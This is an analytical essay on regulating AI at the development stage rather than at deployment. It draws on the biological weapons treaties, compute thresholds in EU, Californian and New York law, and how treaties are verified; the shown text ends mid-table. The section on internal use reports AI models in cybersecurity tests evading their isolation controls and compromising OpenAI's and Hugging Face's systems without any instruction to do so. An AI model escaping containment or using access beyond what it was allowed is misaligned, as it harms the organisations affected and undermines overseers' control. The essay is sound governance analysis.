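# Can dangerous AI capabilities be governed at development rather than deployment?

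## The stages at which a dangerous capability can be governed

A government that wants to prevent harm from a dangerous technology can ban making it, ban possessing it, or allow both and punish harmful use. The first wave of policy on artificial intelligence (AI) concentrated on testing systems shortly before their wide deployment, according to *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations. The article calls for rules that apply earlier, because a dangerous system can cause harm before anyone sells it. Whether rules on development could work between rival states depends heavily on whether one state can check that another follows them.

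States have already tried both approaches with biological weapons. In 1925 they banned the use of these weapons in war, and in 1972 they banned making and possessing them.

### Two treaties on biological weapons

The parties to the Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 accept an existing ban on poison gas in war and extend it to "bacteriological methods of warfare", but only "as between themselves". *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that these words make the Protocol work as a contract. If one side in a war breaks it, the other may respond with the same weapons, and no party owes restraint to a state outside the agreement or to an insurgent group. Several governments stated this in formal reservations when they joined. A state that may retaliate has a reason to keep such weapons, and the Protocol left it free to develop, produce and stockpile them. The United States and the Soviet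 Union both ran offensive biological programmes in the decades that followed.

This narrow scope reflected officials' arguments, at least about gas. In 1920 a commission of military officers advising the League of Nations concluded that limits on peacetime production would not restrict use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. That year the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than for guns and ammunition. In January 1922 a subcommittee at the Washington Naval Conference agreed that research into new war gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised". Its members also thought it impossible to restrict the manufacture of particular gases, because several had growing peacetime uses. Technology with both peaceful and harmful applications is usually called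 dual-use. Some delegates thought that laws might cap the quantities produced, but most did not.

Half a century later, states banned production of biological weapons anyway. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, describes it as a supplement to the 1925 Protocol, which covered only use. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents and toxins whose type and quantity have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", or weapons and delivery equipment designed to put such agents to hostile use. The purpose test for agents and toxins is called the general purpose criterion. The Protocol had worked like a contract between states, and the words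 "never in any circumstances" ended that arrangement. As Zanders points out, each state now commits itself separately, whatever its enemies do, and most parties have withdrawn their old reservations to the Protocol.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention mentions neither research nor use. The parties addressed use at their Fourth Review Conference, whose *Final Document* (1996) reaffirms that any use of agents or toxins without a peaceful purpose "is effectively a violation of Article I". The International Committee of the Red Cross gives the reasoning as "use presupposes possession", since a state cannot use a weapon it has never held. Banning possession therefore also bans use, but states could keep their stockpiles if only use were banned.

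The conference went less far on research. It appealed to scientists to support only work with a peaceful justification, and it declared that open-air releases of harmful pathogens without such a justification are inconsistent with Article I. Neither statement defines when research becomes development, and the Convention has no inspectors.

### What an AI developer makes

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of working code. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions programmers write line by line. In training, programmers set up a network containing billions of adjustable numbers and feed it very large amounts of data, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in an ordinary computer file. Anyone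 with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It can be estimated from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed actually used, and the length of the run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can also be calculated from the model's design and the amount of training data. An outsider with both sets of figures could therefore compare the two results.

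The chips are in data centres, which supply them with electricity and cooling. Baker and colleagues, a group mostly at the research organisation RAND, distinguish the data centre from the cluster, the computing equipment inside it, because one data centre can host several clusters. They use "large-scale" only for work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. In early 2025, the most advanced developers were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips.

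### From research to use by others

An AI capability passes through six stages between the first idea and its effects on the public, and a rule can apply at any of them.

| Stage | What a rule would forbid | Nearest counterpart for biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work on certain methods or experiments | None in Article I |
| Training | Producing a model of a certain size or kind, or without set precautions | "Develop, produce" |
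| Holding | Keeping the weights of such a model, running or not | "Stockpile", "retain" |
| Internal use | The developer's own use of an unreleased model for certain tasks | No separate term |
| Release | Giving outsiders access to the model or its weights | The ban on transfer in Article III |
| Use by others | Particular applications by customers or the public | The Geneva Protocol's ban on use in war |

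Research is the hardest stage to reverse. Koonin (2026) stresses in *Regulating AI Development* that the basic design of today's language models and the methods for training them are in the open literature. A rule on research could therefore only reach unpublished work. Baker and colleagues do mention limiting experiments with new algorithms that use a lot of compute, as a way to gain time, though one with serious drawbacks.

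At the training stage, a rule might cap training compute, exclude certain data, or pause a run until the developer shows it is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It is accompanied by OpenAI's own early guidelines. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

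CFG explains why a model that just sits on a server might need regulation. A developer may build a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose to study it, and then decide against deploying it. Its weights can still be stolen, or leak by mistake, as those of Meta's LLaMA model did. A rule on holding such weights might require the developer to delete them, or allow it to keep them only under guard.

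Internal use can also do damage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which the company ran its own models with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, along with systems belonging to Hugging Face, an outside company that nobody had told them to target. A rule that covered only release would not have applied to those tests. The case is weaker support for a ban on training, since a rule on how developers contain models during testing would have been aimed at the same danger.

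A developer can release a model in two ways. It can let customers send requests to a model that stays on computers it controls, and can later cut them off. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model, and then it cannot recall the copies. Under a rule that Baker and colleagues give as an example for this stage, developers would test how far a model eases access to weapons of mass destruction and, if the risk proved unmanageable, would have to reduce it before large-scale deployment. The final stage, where law is most familiar, is the use of a system by others, such as an employer, a bank, a hospital or a police force.

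Rules on training or holding a model are development-stage rules, whether or not the developer ever releases it, and rules on release or on what people do with a model are use-stage rules. Internal use is harder to classify because a rule on it governs what people do with a model, but the evidence of a breach is inside the developer's premises, much as it is for training. Companies divide the stages in their own ways. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment, with no separate heading for holding.

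The stages also don't always happen in order. A customer who downloads an open-weight model and trains it further returns to the training stage and produces a new model. CFG expects the stages to blur further as companies build systems that keep learning after deployment, which would make pre-release tests out of date.

### What verification means

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule and using it to judge compliance. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, divides the process into five parts. The first is the treaty's wording, which determines what analysts look for. Monitoring then collects data, by satellite or through visits. Analysts use the data to work out what the other country is doing, and evaluation determines whether that complies with the treaty. If it does not, the last part is resolution,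 which can range from a diplomatic query to leaving the treaty.

Outsiders tend to underrate evaluation. Some of the data will stay ambiguous however good the satellites are, and political leaders then have to decide how much the ambiguity matters. In *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, Revill (2023) found no clear agreement among parties to the Biological Weapons Convention even on what verifying it would mean. His working definition combines data collection and analysis, by methods that all parties accept, with a final political judgement, because the evidence will often fall well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Baker and colleagues use "verification" to mean detecting parties that break the rules, and treat penalising or stopping them as a separate step.

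No treaty is completely verifiable, as Woolf says, so governments have needed a standard for how much verification is enough. In the 1970s, during the arms talks with the Soviet Union, the United States judged a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. A treaty could meet that standard even if a handful of hidden missiles went unnoticed, because each side had thousands. Officials under President Reagan thought this too lax. They asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch minor violations, because they thought letting those pass was politically damaging. The gap between the two standards shrank once there was a treaty to defend. In 1988 Paul Nitze, an adviser in that administration, promised the Senate "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

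Allan Krass argued for adequacy in *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (1985), a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He wrote that a standard that treats every possible violation as equally important will not survive the political quarrels it causes. In *Verifying the Unverifiable*, Chevrier (2016) applied the two concepts to the Biological Weapons Convention and concluded that it meets the adequate standard, despite its reputation as a treaty that is hard to verify. Adequacy depends on how much a hidden violation could achieve before others respond, so limited monitoring may be enough where a violation could achieve little in that time.

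The time element of the definition is awkward for AI. A large training run lasts months, so a monitor who notices one halfway through still has time to act. Copying the finished weights takes seconds, and a monitor who first learns of the model afterwards may have no way of knowing how many copies exist. The earlier stage is sometimes easier to monitor for weapons too. Krass wrote that a ban on testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads would have been simple to verify in the 1960s, but that checking their deployment after development was extremely difficult, if possible at all.

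### Two positions on development-stage rules

Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former US Under Secretary for Science, holds that governments can regulate the use of AI at home but cannot regulate its development worldwide. He considers rules on AI in hiring, lending or medical diagnosis workable, and many are already in force or on the way. He sees frontier development as different because dozens of nations pursue it, anyone can buy or rent the computing power, and no jurisdiction acting alone can limit what capabilities exist. He would still have American developers keep detailed safety records open to a government body, and he favours narrow international agreements, for instance on AI systems that design biological weapons, though he denies that such measures amount to control of development.

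Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on both large-scale development and large-scale deployment. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features inside the chips, devices attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. They caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against a determined cheat, and that the technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress.

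The two positions address somewhat different cases. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion weights, trained on a rented cluster that looks from outside like weather forecasting. Baker and colleagues restrict their claim to work on thousands of chips for months, and they allow that a frontier model might be dangerous even in small-scale use, which most of their layers would miss. Part of the dispute is therefore about how large an effort a dangerous capability requires, and the rest is about whether an outsider with some access could tell one large computation from another.

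## Defining what a development rule forbids

Inspectors can only look for what a rule describes, so drafters have to define what is forbidden before anyone counts chips. They can define a forbidden AI model by its purpose, the amount of computing used to train it, what it can do in tests, or the size of its developer. The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it forbids by purpose. The main AI laws that apply before a model's release mostly use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

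| Definition | What an inspector has to observe | When the answer is available | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intentions, or outward signs of them | At any stage, if at all | Weapons work and defensive work can look the same |
| Training compute | Chips, running time, records of the run | Before training, as an estimate | The same capability comes to need less compute |
| Tested capability | The model itself, running | After some training | The model exists by the time it fails the test |
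| Size or spending | The developer's accounts | Before training | Smaller developers catch up |

### Purpose

The general purpose criterion begins with "microbial or other biological agents, or toxins whatever their origin or method of production". The words "or other" extend the ban beyond microbes, and "whatever their origin or method of production" extends it to toxins made by chemical synthesis as well as those from living organisms.

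The next words, "of types and in quantities", set two tests, one for the kind of agent and one for the amount. A laboratory can justify a few vials of anthrax bacteria as material for vaccine research, but it would struggle to justify a tonne. The purpose must be prophylactic (preventing disease, as vaccines do), protective (such as work on masks and detectors) or otherwise peaceful. The last clause covers weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins" in war or for any other hostile purpose.

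This wording names no pathogen or technique, so the parties did not have to amend it when gene editing arrived. Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that it also covers a pathogen designed with AI, because the product is still a biological agent. A fixed list would have needed revision each time. The parties have still disagreed about the wording's scope. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands held that the Convention does not cover insects.

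The drawback of this flexibility is that intent becomes part of the offence. The same freezer of bacteria can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its owner plans to do with it. Bijl and colleagues consider intent practically impossible to prove.

Defensive research is the hard case, and the best-known example is the American Project Clear Vision. Between 1997 and 2000, the Battelle Memorial Institute, under contract to the CIA, secretly examined Soviet biological bomblets, small bombs that scatter an agent over a target. The stated aim was to learn how well the bomblets spread their contents. Reporters for the *New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001. The US government, which had left it out of its yearly declarations to the other parties, maintained that the work was defensive and therefore fully consistent with the Convention.

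People still dispute that, and both sides can cite the wording. The clause on agents makes an exception for protective purposes, but the clause on weapons does not repeat it. A critic can say that a bomblet is designed for hostile use whoever holds it, and a defender can answer that a device used to measure a threat has no hostile purpose. An inspector at Battelle would have found bomblets and data on how they disperse an agent. An offensive programme would have both too, so the inspector's finding would have depended on the motive for the work.

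Bijl and colleagues propose to avoid this problem by judging conduct. Assessors would rate a facility from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, then average the scores. An average in the worst tier could justify a formal investigation without proof of hostile intent. Inspectors can observe most of these things, such as whether a biosafety committee exists or whether the stored samples exceed what the research needs. But a disciplined weapons programme might keep excellent safety records, and averaging could hide the most important score. A facility that conceals its protocols but does everything else well would score 4 on transparency and 1 on the rest, for an average of 1.75. The proposal is more promising for finding careless laboratories than well-run secret ones.

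A purpose test for AI would also lose the clause most useful to inspectors, the one about quantity. A tonne of anthrax bacteria is suspicious because there is so much of it, but one copy of a model's weights is enough for any purpose. A general-purpose model also nearly always has peaceful uses. A developer that trains a model to break into computer networks can say, perhaps truthfully, that it wants to test defences. The test might suit narrow systems better. If a developer trains a model only on data about making pathogens more transmissible, the choice of data is some evidence of purpose.

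### Counting compute

A compute threshold leaves motive out. For a standard language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula C ≈ 6PD estimates training compute (C, in FLOP) from the number of parameters (P, mostly the weights) and the number of tokens (D), the fragments of words that make up the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per weight for each token. The network does one multiplication and one addition to produce a prediction, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the weight. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The formula fits "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. Many newer models use only some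 of their weights for each token, so they need fewer operations.

An inspector could compare this figure with an estimate from the hardware. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation assumed in the European Commission's worked examples, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 20 million hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or 2,000 hours on 10,000 of them. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, and the Commission counts all operations equally, so an inspector who assumes the wrong number format will be off by a factor of about two.

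The rule must also specify which operations count. The Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer discards, but excludes safety tests and failed experiments. Developers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU's main threshold. This margin matters little when crossing the threshold means submitting a form, but if crossing it broke a treaty, rival governments could argue about the margin for years.

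### The thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the amount of training compute before the main training run, so the notice can be due before the model exists. The developer must then assess and reduce risk throughout the model's life, which the Commission takes to begin with that run.

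The Act still binds only companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are placed on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the Union. A company that trained a very large model and used it only for research would have no duty under the Act to notify anyone.

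California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the dangers of internal use, and regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from internal use. The law also requires a public report when a model is released.

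New York's RAISE Act has the same two figures. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, goes further than California's because no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Filing is therefore a condition of training. The statement identifies the company, its offices, owners and contacts, but the statute does not require it to describe the model.

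All three laws therefore impose some duty before release, but none forbids a training run because of its size. They also rely on the developer to say when it has crossed the threshold. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and must consider how far anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

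### The limits in treaty proposals

Some proposals for international agreements contain outright bans. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that four include a figure. The four, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

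| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. A ban at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would also come too late to prevent the training of models that already exist. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, cites the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. An agreement at that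 level would have to address who may keep existing models as well as who may train new ones.

The caps on processing speed are easier to inspect because they limit the hardware. A speed of 10^19 FLOP per second is roughly the peak output of 10,000 H100 chips, and an inspector on site can count chips without learning what they are computing. The caps also cover machines that could be used to break the main rule but have not been. However, they also restrict large clusters used only to serve customers or model the weather.

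A lower limit on computing forbids more but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the weakest part of any agreement on such a limit is finding hidden facilities, which gets harder as the forbidden amount of computing fits into smaller buildings.

### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

Training methods improve, so the compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves every year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP when drafters set the threshold would take 10^25 after a little over three years and 10^24 in under seven. At that rate, ten years of research would cover the gap between the strictest and loosest treaty proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a decline of this kind and say that thresholds must come down with it, though they do not estimate the rate. They add that better chips, and methods for training across slow connections,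 let the same amount of compute fit into smaller or more scattered sites. This makes a threshold harder to enforce even if the compute needed for a given capability stays the same.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a model's training compute can fail to reflect its danger. Its main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Many people had expected a much larger model. Then o3-mini, a small model released a few months after the full-size o1, matched it in mathematics and coding. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute either model took, so the case can't be used to estimate a rate of progress. But it makes it likely that a model with strong programming abilities, which matter for cyberattacks, stayed under a threshold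 of 10^26 operations.

As part of the change, developers moved more compute to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. When governments first wrote compute thresholds, the usual view was that about 99% of training compute went into the earlier stage, pre-training. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to grow. The EU and California both include post-training in their compute totals, but a threshold counts all operations equally. If an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more capability than one used for reading text, two models with the same total can differ greatly in capability.

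Thresholds on training compute don't count inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. Reasoning models do better on many tasks when they use more inference, and a user can also run dozens of small models in parallel on parts of one problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan judged in 2025 that inference and related techniques would contribute about as much to frontier capabilities as training compute did. A regulator could count inference too, but then every popular model would eventually cross the threshold through ordinary use.

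Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger one, opens a wider gap. The European Commission does not require developers to count the compute that trained the parent model. Suppose a second company uses the earlier model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to write a trillion tokens of private training text. At about two operations per weight per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold, yet the new model may have picked up much of its parent's skill. The Commission's choice is understandable, since counting the parent's compute would bring many small models under the rules. California's definition has no provision on distillation.

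A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that aren't at the frontier. Sexton cites a projection that 357 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2030, 239 of them above 10^26. A regulator may therefore end up with hundreds of ordinary models above the threshold and a few dangerous ones below it. The EU has some protection against both problems, because the Commission can change the threshold, designate a model below it, or accept evidence that a model above it is not exceptional. In practice, developers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, but whether the rules apply depends on the model's capabilities.

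A treaty would have trouble copying this, because rival governments would have to agree on each revision, and each would know which of its own companies the new number would restrict. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids that problem by setting no numerical limits, but that leaves inspectors nothing to measure. I don't expect any wording to escape this trade-off entirely.

### Testing for the capability itself

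Compute is only a proxy for the ability to do serious harm, and a rule could name that ability directly. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk contains a possible list: expert-level help in creating a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user. To apply such a rule, an inspector has to run the model on suitable tasks or watch someone else do so. The same weights score higher with more thinking time or better tools, so a pass means only that these testers, with this budget, did not find the ability.

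The greater difficulty is timing, because there are no weights to test before training. A developer can forecast results by extrapolating from smaller models, and the European Commission accepts such forecasts from companies that argue their model is not among the most advanced. But the developer making the forecast also has the most interest in what it shows.

Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A rule could require them to test these checkpoints at set intervals and pause if one crosses a capability threshold. The safety documentation that OpenAI wants developers to produce before continuing a frontier run could include the results. Such tests would narrow the gap considerably, since a developer could stop after a tenth of a run instead of at the end.

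Testing checkpoints during training would not prevent a developer from obtaining a dangerous capability, because a checkpoint that fails the test already has it. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capabilities are hardest to establish during training, and may have no definite level until it ends. A checkpoint might look harmless and then gain the dangerous ability from a modest amount of post-training. The inspector also needs to be sure that the checkpoint being tested came from the run in question. Tests during training can slow a run the developer has declared, but not a hidden one.

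Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. Compulsory tests on a fixed schedule would reduce that incentive, but someone would first have to decide which companies must run them, and that decision cannot depend on the tests' results.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make that decision by looking at the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so an inspector would start with the developer's accounts. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration.

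One argument for regulating AI companies rather than individual models is that the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do. Officials without technical training can also follow a budget more easily than a training method, and a high spending threshold would exempt start-ups. Another argument is that rules for the whole company can cover dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, a company might let a rival state steal an important algorithm, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Company-wide rules also avoid the question of when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on whatever it is training, storing or deploying.

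SB 53, which became law less than three months after their paper, is a hybrid of the kind they describe as a sensible intermediate step. The law covers developers based on the compute they use for training, but many of the duties concern how the company behaves. Revenue is an odd test for the upper tier, however, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a model above 10^26 operations and escape the heavier duties. A test based on spending would include it.

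A company could try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, for instance through the common-control tests in banking law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be conspicuous. That argument is persuasive within one legal system but much less so between rival states, since a government can spread a project's cost over several ministries and no foreign court can order it to open the books. The American state laws do not help here, because New York's definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity.

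An entity rule also specifies who must comply but not what is forbidden, so a ban on developing a particular capability would still need one of the other definitions.

The main objection, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves, is that the approach covers too few developers. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a developer far below $1 billion could produce one that helps someone make a biological weapon. They reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need distinctive rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. They mention strict controls on possessing and using powerful models as one conceivable response, but they worry about the harm to personal liberty and doubt that such controls would work without intensive cooperation between states.

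## Declarations and confidence-building measures

A declaration is a party's own report of its sites, activities or models, and it is usually the first evidence of whether that party is complying with a rule. Under some treaties, inspectors use declarations as a list of places to visit and figures to check. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and since 1987 its parties have relied on a yearly exchange of forms that nobody verifies. AI developers must now submit several reports to governments, so it is useful to know what this exchange has achieved.

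### How the yearly exchange works

The parties created the exchange at their Second Review Conference in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about each other's biological work. The Convention's text does not mention the exchange. Experts designed the forms the next year, and parties began submitting them soon after. The parties call the items confidence-building measures, or CBMs.

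Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024), trace how the list of measures grew. It began with four items: laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. The Third Review Conference in 1991 added biodefence programmes, legislation, past offensive programmes and vaccine factories. In 2011 the parties dropped Form D, on scientific contacts, and made minor changes to some other forms. They have not revised the forms since, and in August 2026 delegates in Geneva were still arguing about how to update them, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

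| Form | Information requested |
|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Research centres and laboratories, chiefly those with the highest level of containment |
| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes |
| B | Unusual outbreaks of disease |
| C | Relevant scientific publications |
| E | National laws and regulations |
| F | Past offensive programmes |
| G | Facilities that produce vaccines for people |

A cover sheet lets a government answer "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for any of them. Each return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April, though UNODA's *How to submit* tells governments that a late return is much better than none. All parties can read every return, but UNODA posts a return on an open website only if the government that submitted it agrees. Shearer and colleagues found that 31 of the 104 returns for 2023 were public.

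Governments disagree about whether they have to file. The 1986 conference called the measures "politically binding", which some of the officials whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed read as an obligation and others as encouragement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, legally obliges its parties to declare certain chemicals and plants within 90 days of the end of each year. The OPCW (2026), which carries out that treaty, names the 72 states that met the latest deadline, and its inspectors can visit the plants.

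### Who files and who reads

Before 2021, no more than half of the Convention's parties submitted a return in any year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a bulletin for observers of the Geneva meetings, reports 106 returns for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024, about 60% of today's 189 parties. (Shearer and colleagues' lower figure for 2023 excludes second versions from countries that filed twice.) Another 102 had come in by mid-August 2025, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, according to a briefing that month by Daniel Feakes, head of the Convention's small support unit, transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Governments have also become more punctual, with 67 meeting the April deadline in 2025, up from 39 in 2020.

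Filing records vary widely among the parties. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that 60 parties filed every year from 2020 to mid-2025 and 76 filed in some of those years. The other 53 filed nothing in that period, and 35 of them have never filed. Smith and colleagues attribute the missing filings more to staff shortages and frequent turnover than to political resistance. The number of parties that had never filed was 62 in 2020 and fell as Feakes's unit ran training courses, which supports their explanation. Voluntary donations fund most of that work, and Feakes warned that the gains could reverse if the money stopped.

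Full participation would not solve the deeper problem that each government has to analyse the returns itself. Shearer and colleagues, who interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, found that no body under the Convention has the job of compiling or summarising the returns, and none checks them for accuracy or asks governments to resolve discrepancies. The support unit distributes and counts the returns.

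Few officials seem to look at other countries' returns. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit asked national contact points for the Convention whether they did. Of the about 60 who answered, 7% said regularly, 34% said sometimes, and 59% said hardly or not at all. Feakes cautioned that the group might not be representative, but people who travel to Geneva for such a workshop probably take more interest in the returns than their colleagues at home.

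The returns also contain unintentional errors. Governments differ on what counts as biodefence, translations of key terms vary, and the official who fills in the forms often has no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Some interviewees thought the forms were out of date. Floor space and staff numbers were reasonable signs of a weapons effort when such an effort needed large-scale production. A small team can now do much of the same research, often in laboratories below the highest containment level, and the forms may miss those laboratories.

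Feakes told the delegates that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to judge compliance. Diplomats often use "declaration" only for a report that a treaty legally requires, which is narrower than its meaning here.

### What the Soviet Union and Russia declared

Russia's delegate told the same meeting that his country had taken part every year since 1987 and volunteered more information than the forms require. By that account, the Soviet Union submitted five rounds of returns before it dissolved at the end of 1991. Throughout that period it ran a covert, forbidden programme while claiming to comply.

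Before the exchange began, the United States had already assessed that the Soviets maintained "an offensive biological warfare program and capabilities", in its compliance report for 1984, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. Moscow confirmed this in April 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin banned the work. The headline in *Izvestiya*, translated in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, was "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". Seven months earlier, the Soviet Union had contributed to a background document on compliance for the Third Review Conference.

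The early forms made this deception easier. Until 1991 none of them covered offensive work, so a government could hide a weapons programme by leaving out a laboratory or misdescribing it, and never had to deny in writing that the programme existed. Form F, added in 1991, did cover offensive work, and the first answers were due in April 1992. Russia's answers did not satisfy everyone, and in September 1992, after talks with the United States and Britain, it agreed to provide "further clarification" of them, according to the joint statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. It also promised information about dismantlement and a role for independent scientists in investigating disputed cases. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992) reported that a State Department spokesman, announcing the deal, said Washington had known of the Soviet violation "for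 many years".

The returns therefore did not expose the programme, and American analysts had reached their conclusion without them. But Form F gave the other two governments particular answers to dispute, which is easier than demanding that a state confess in general terms.

The dispute continues. In April 2021 the State Department assessed that Russia still "maintains an offensive [biological weapons] program" (quoted in NDU Press, 2023). This is one government's assessment of a rival. If it is right, Russia has run a second covert programme while submitting the unbroken series of returns that the delegate in Geneva cited as evidence of good faith.

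South Africa similarly never declared Project Coast on Form F. The programme ran from 1981 to 1995 and included offensive and defensive biological research, as a 300-page study based on public documents established in 2002. *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014), a paper from the Institute for Security Studies, argues that the lack of any explicit acknowledgement of this omission calls the form's whole value into question. By then there was plenty of evidence to compare with South Africa's return, but no one was responsible for comparing them.

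### What AI developers report

Most of the reporting duties on AI developers are new, and they differ in who can follow up.

| Report | Who files | Content | When | Recipient | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
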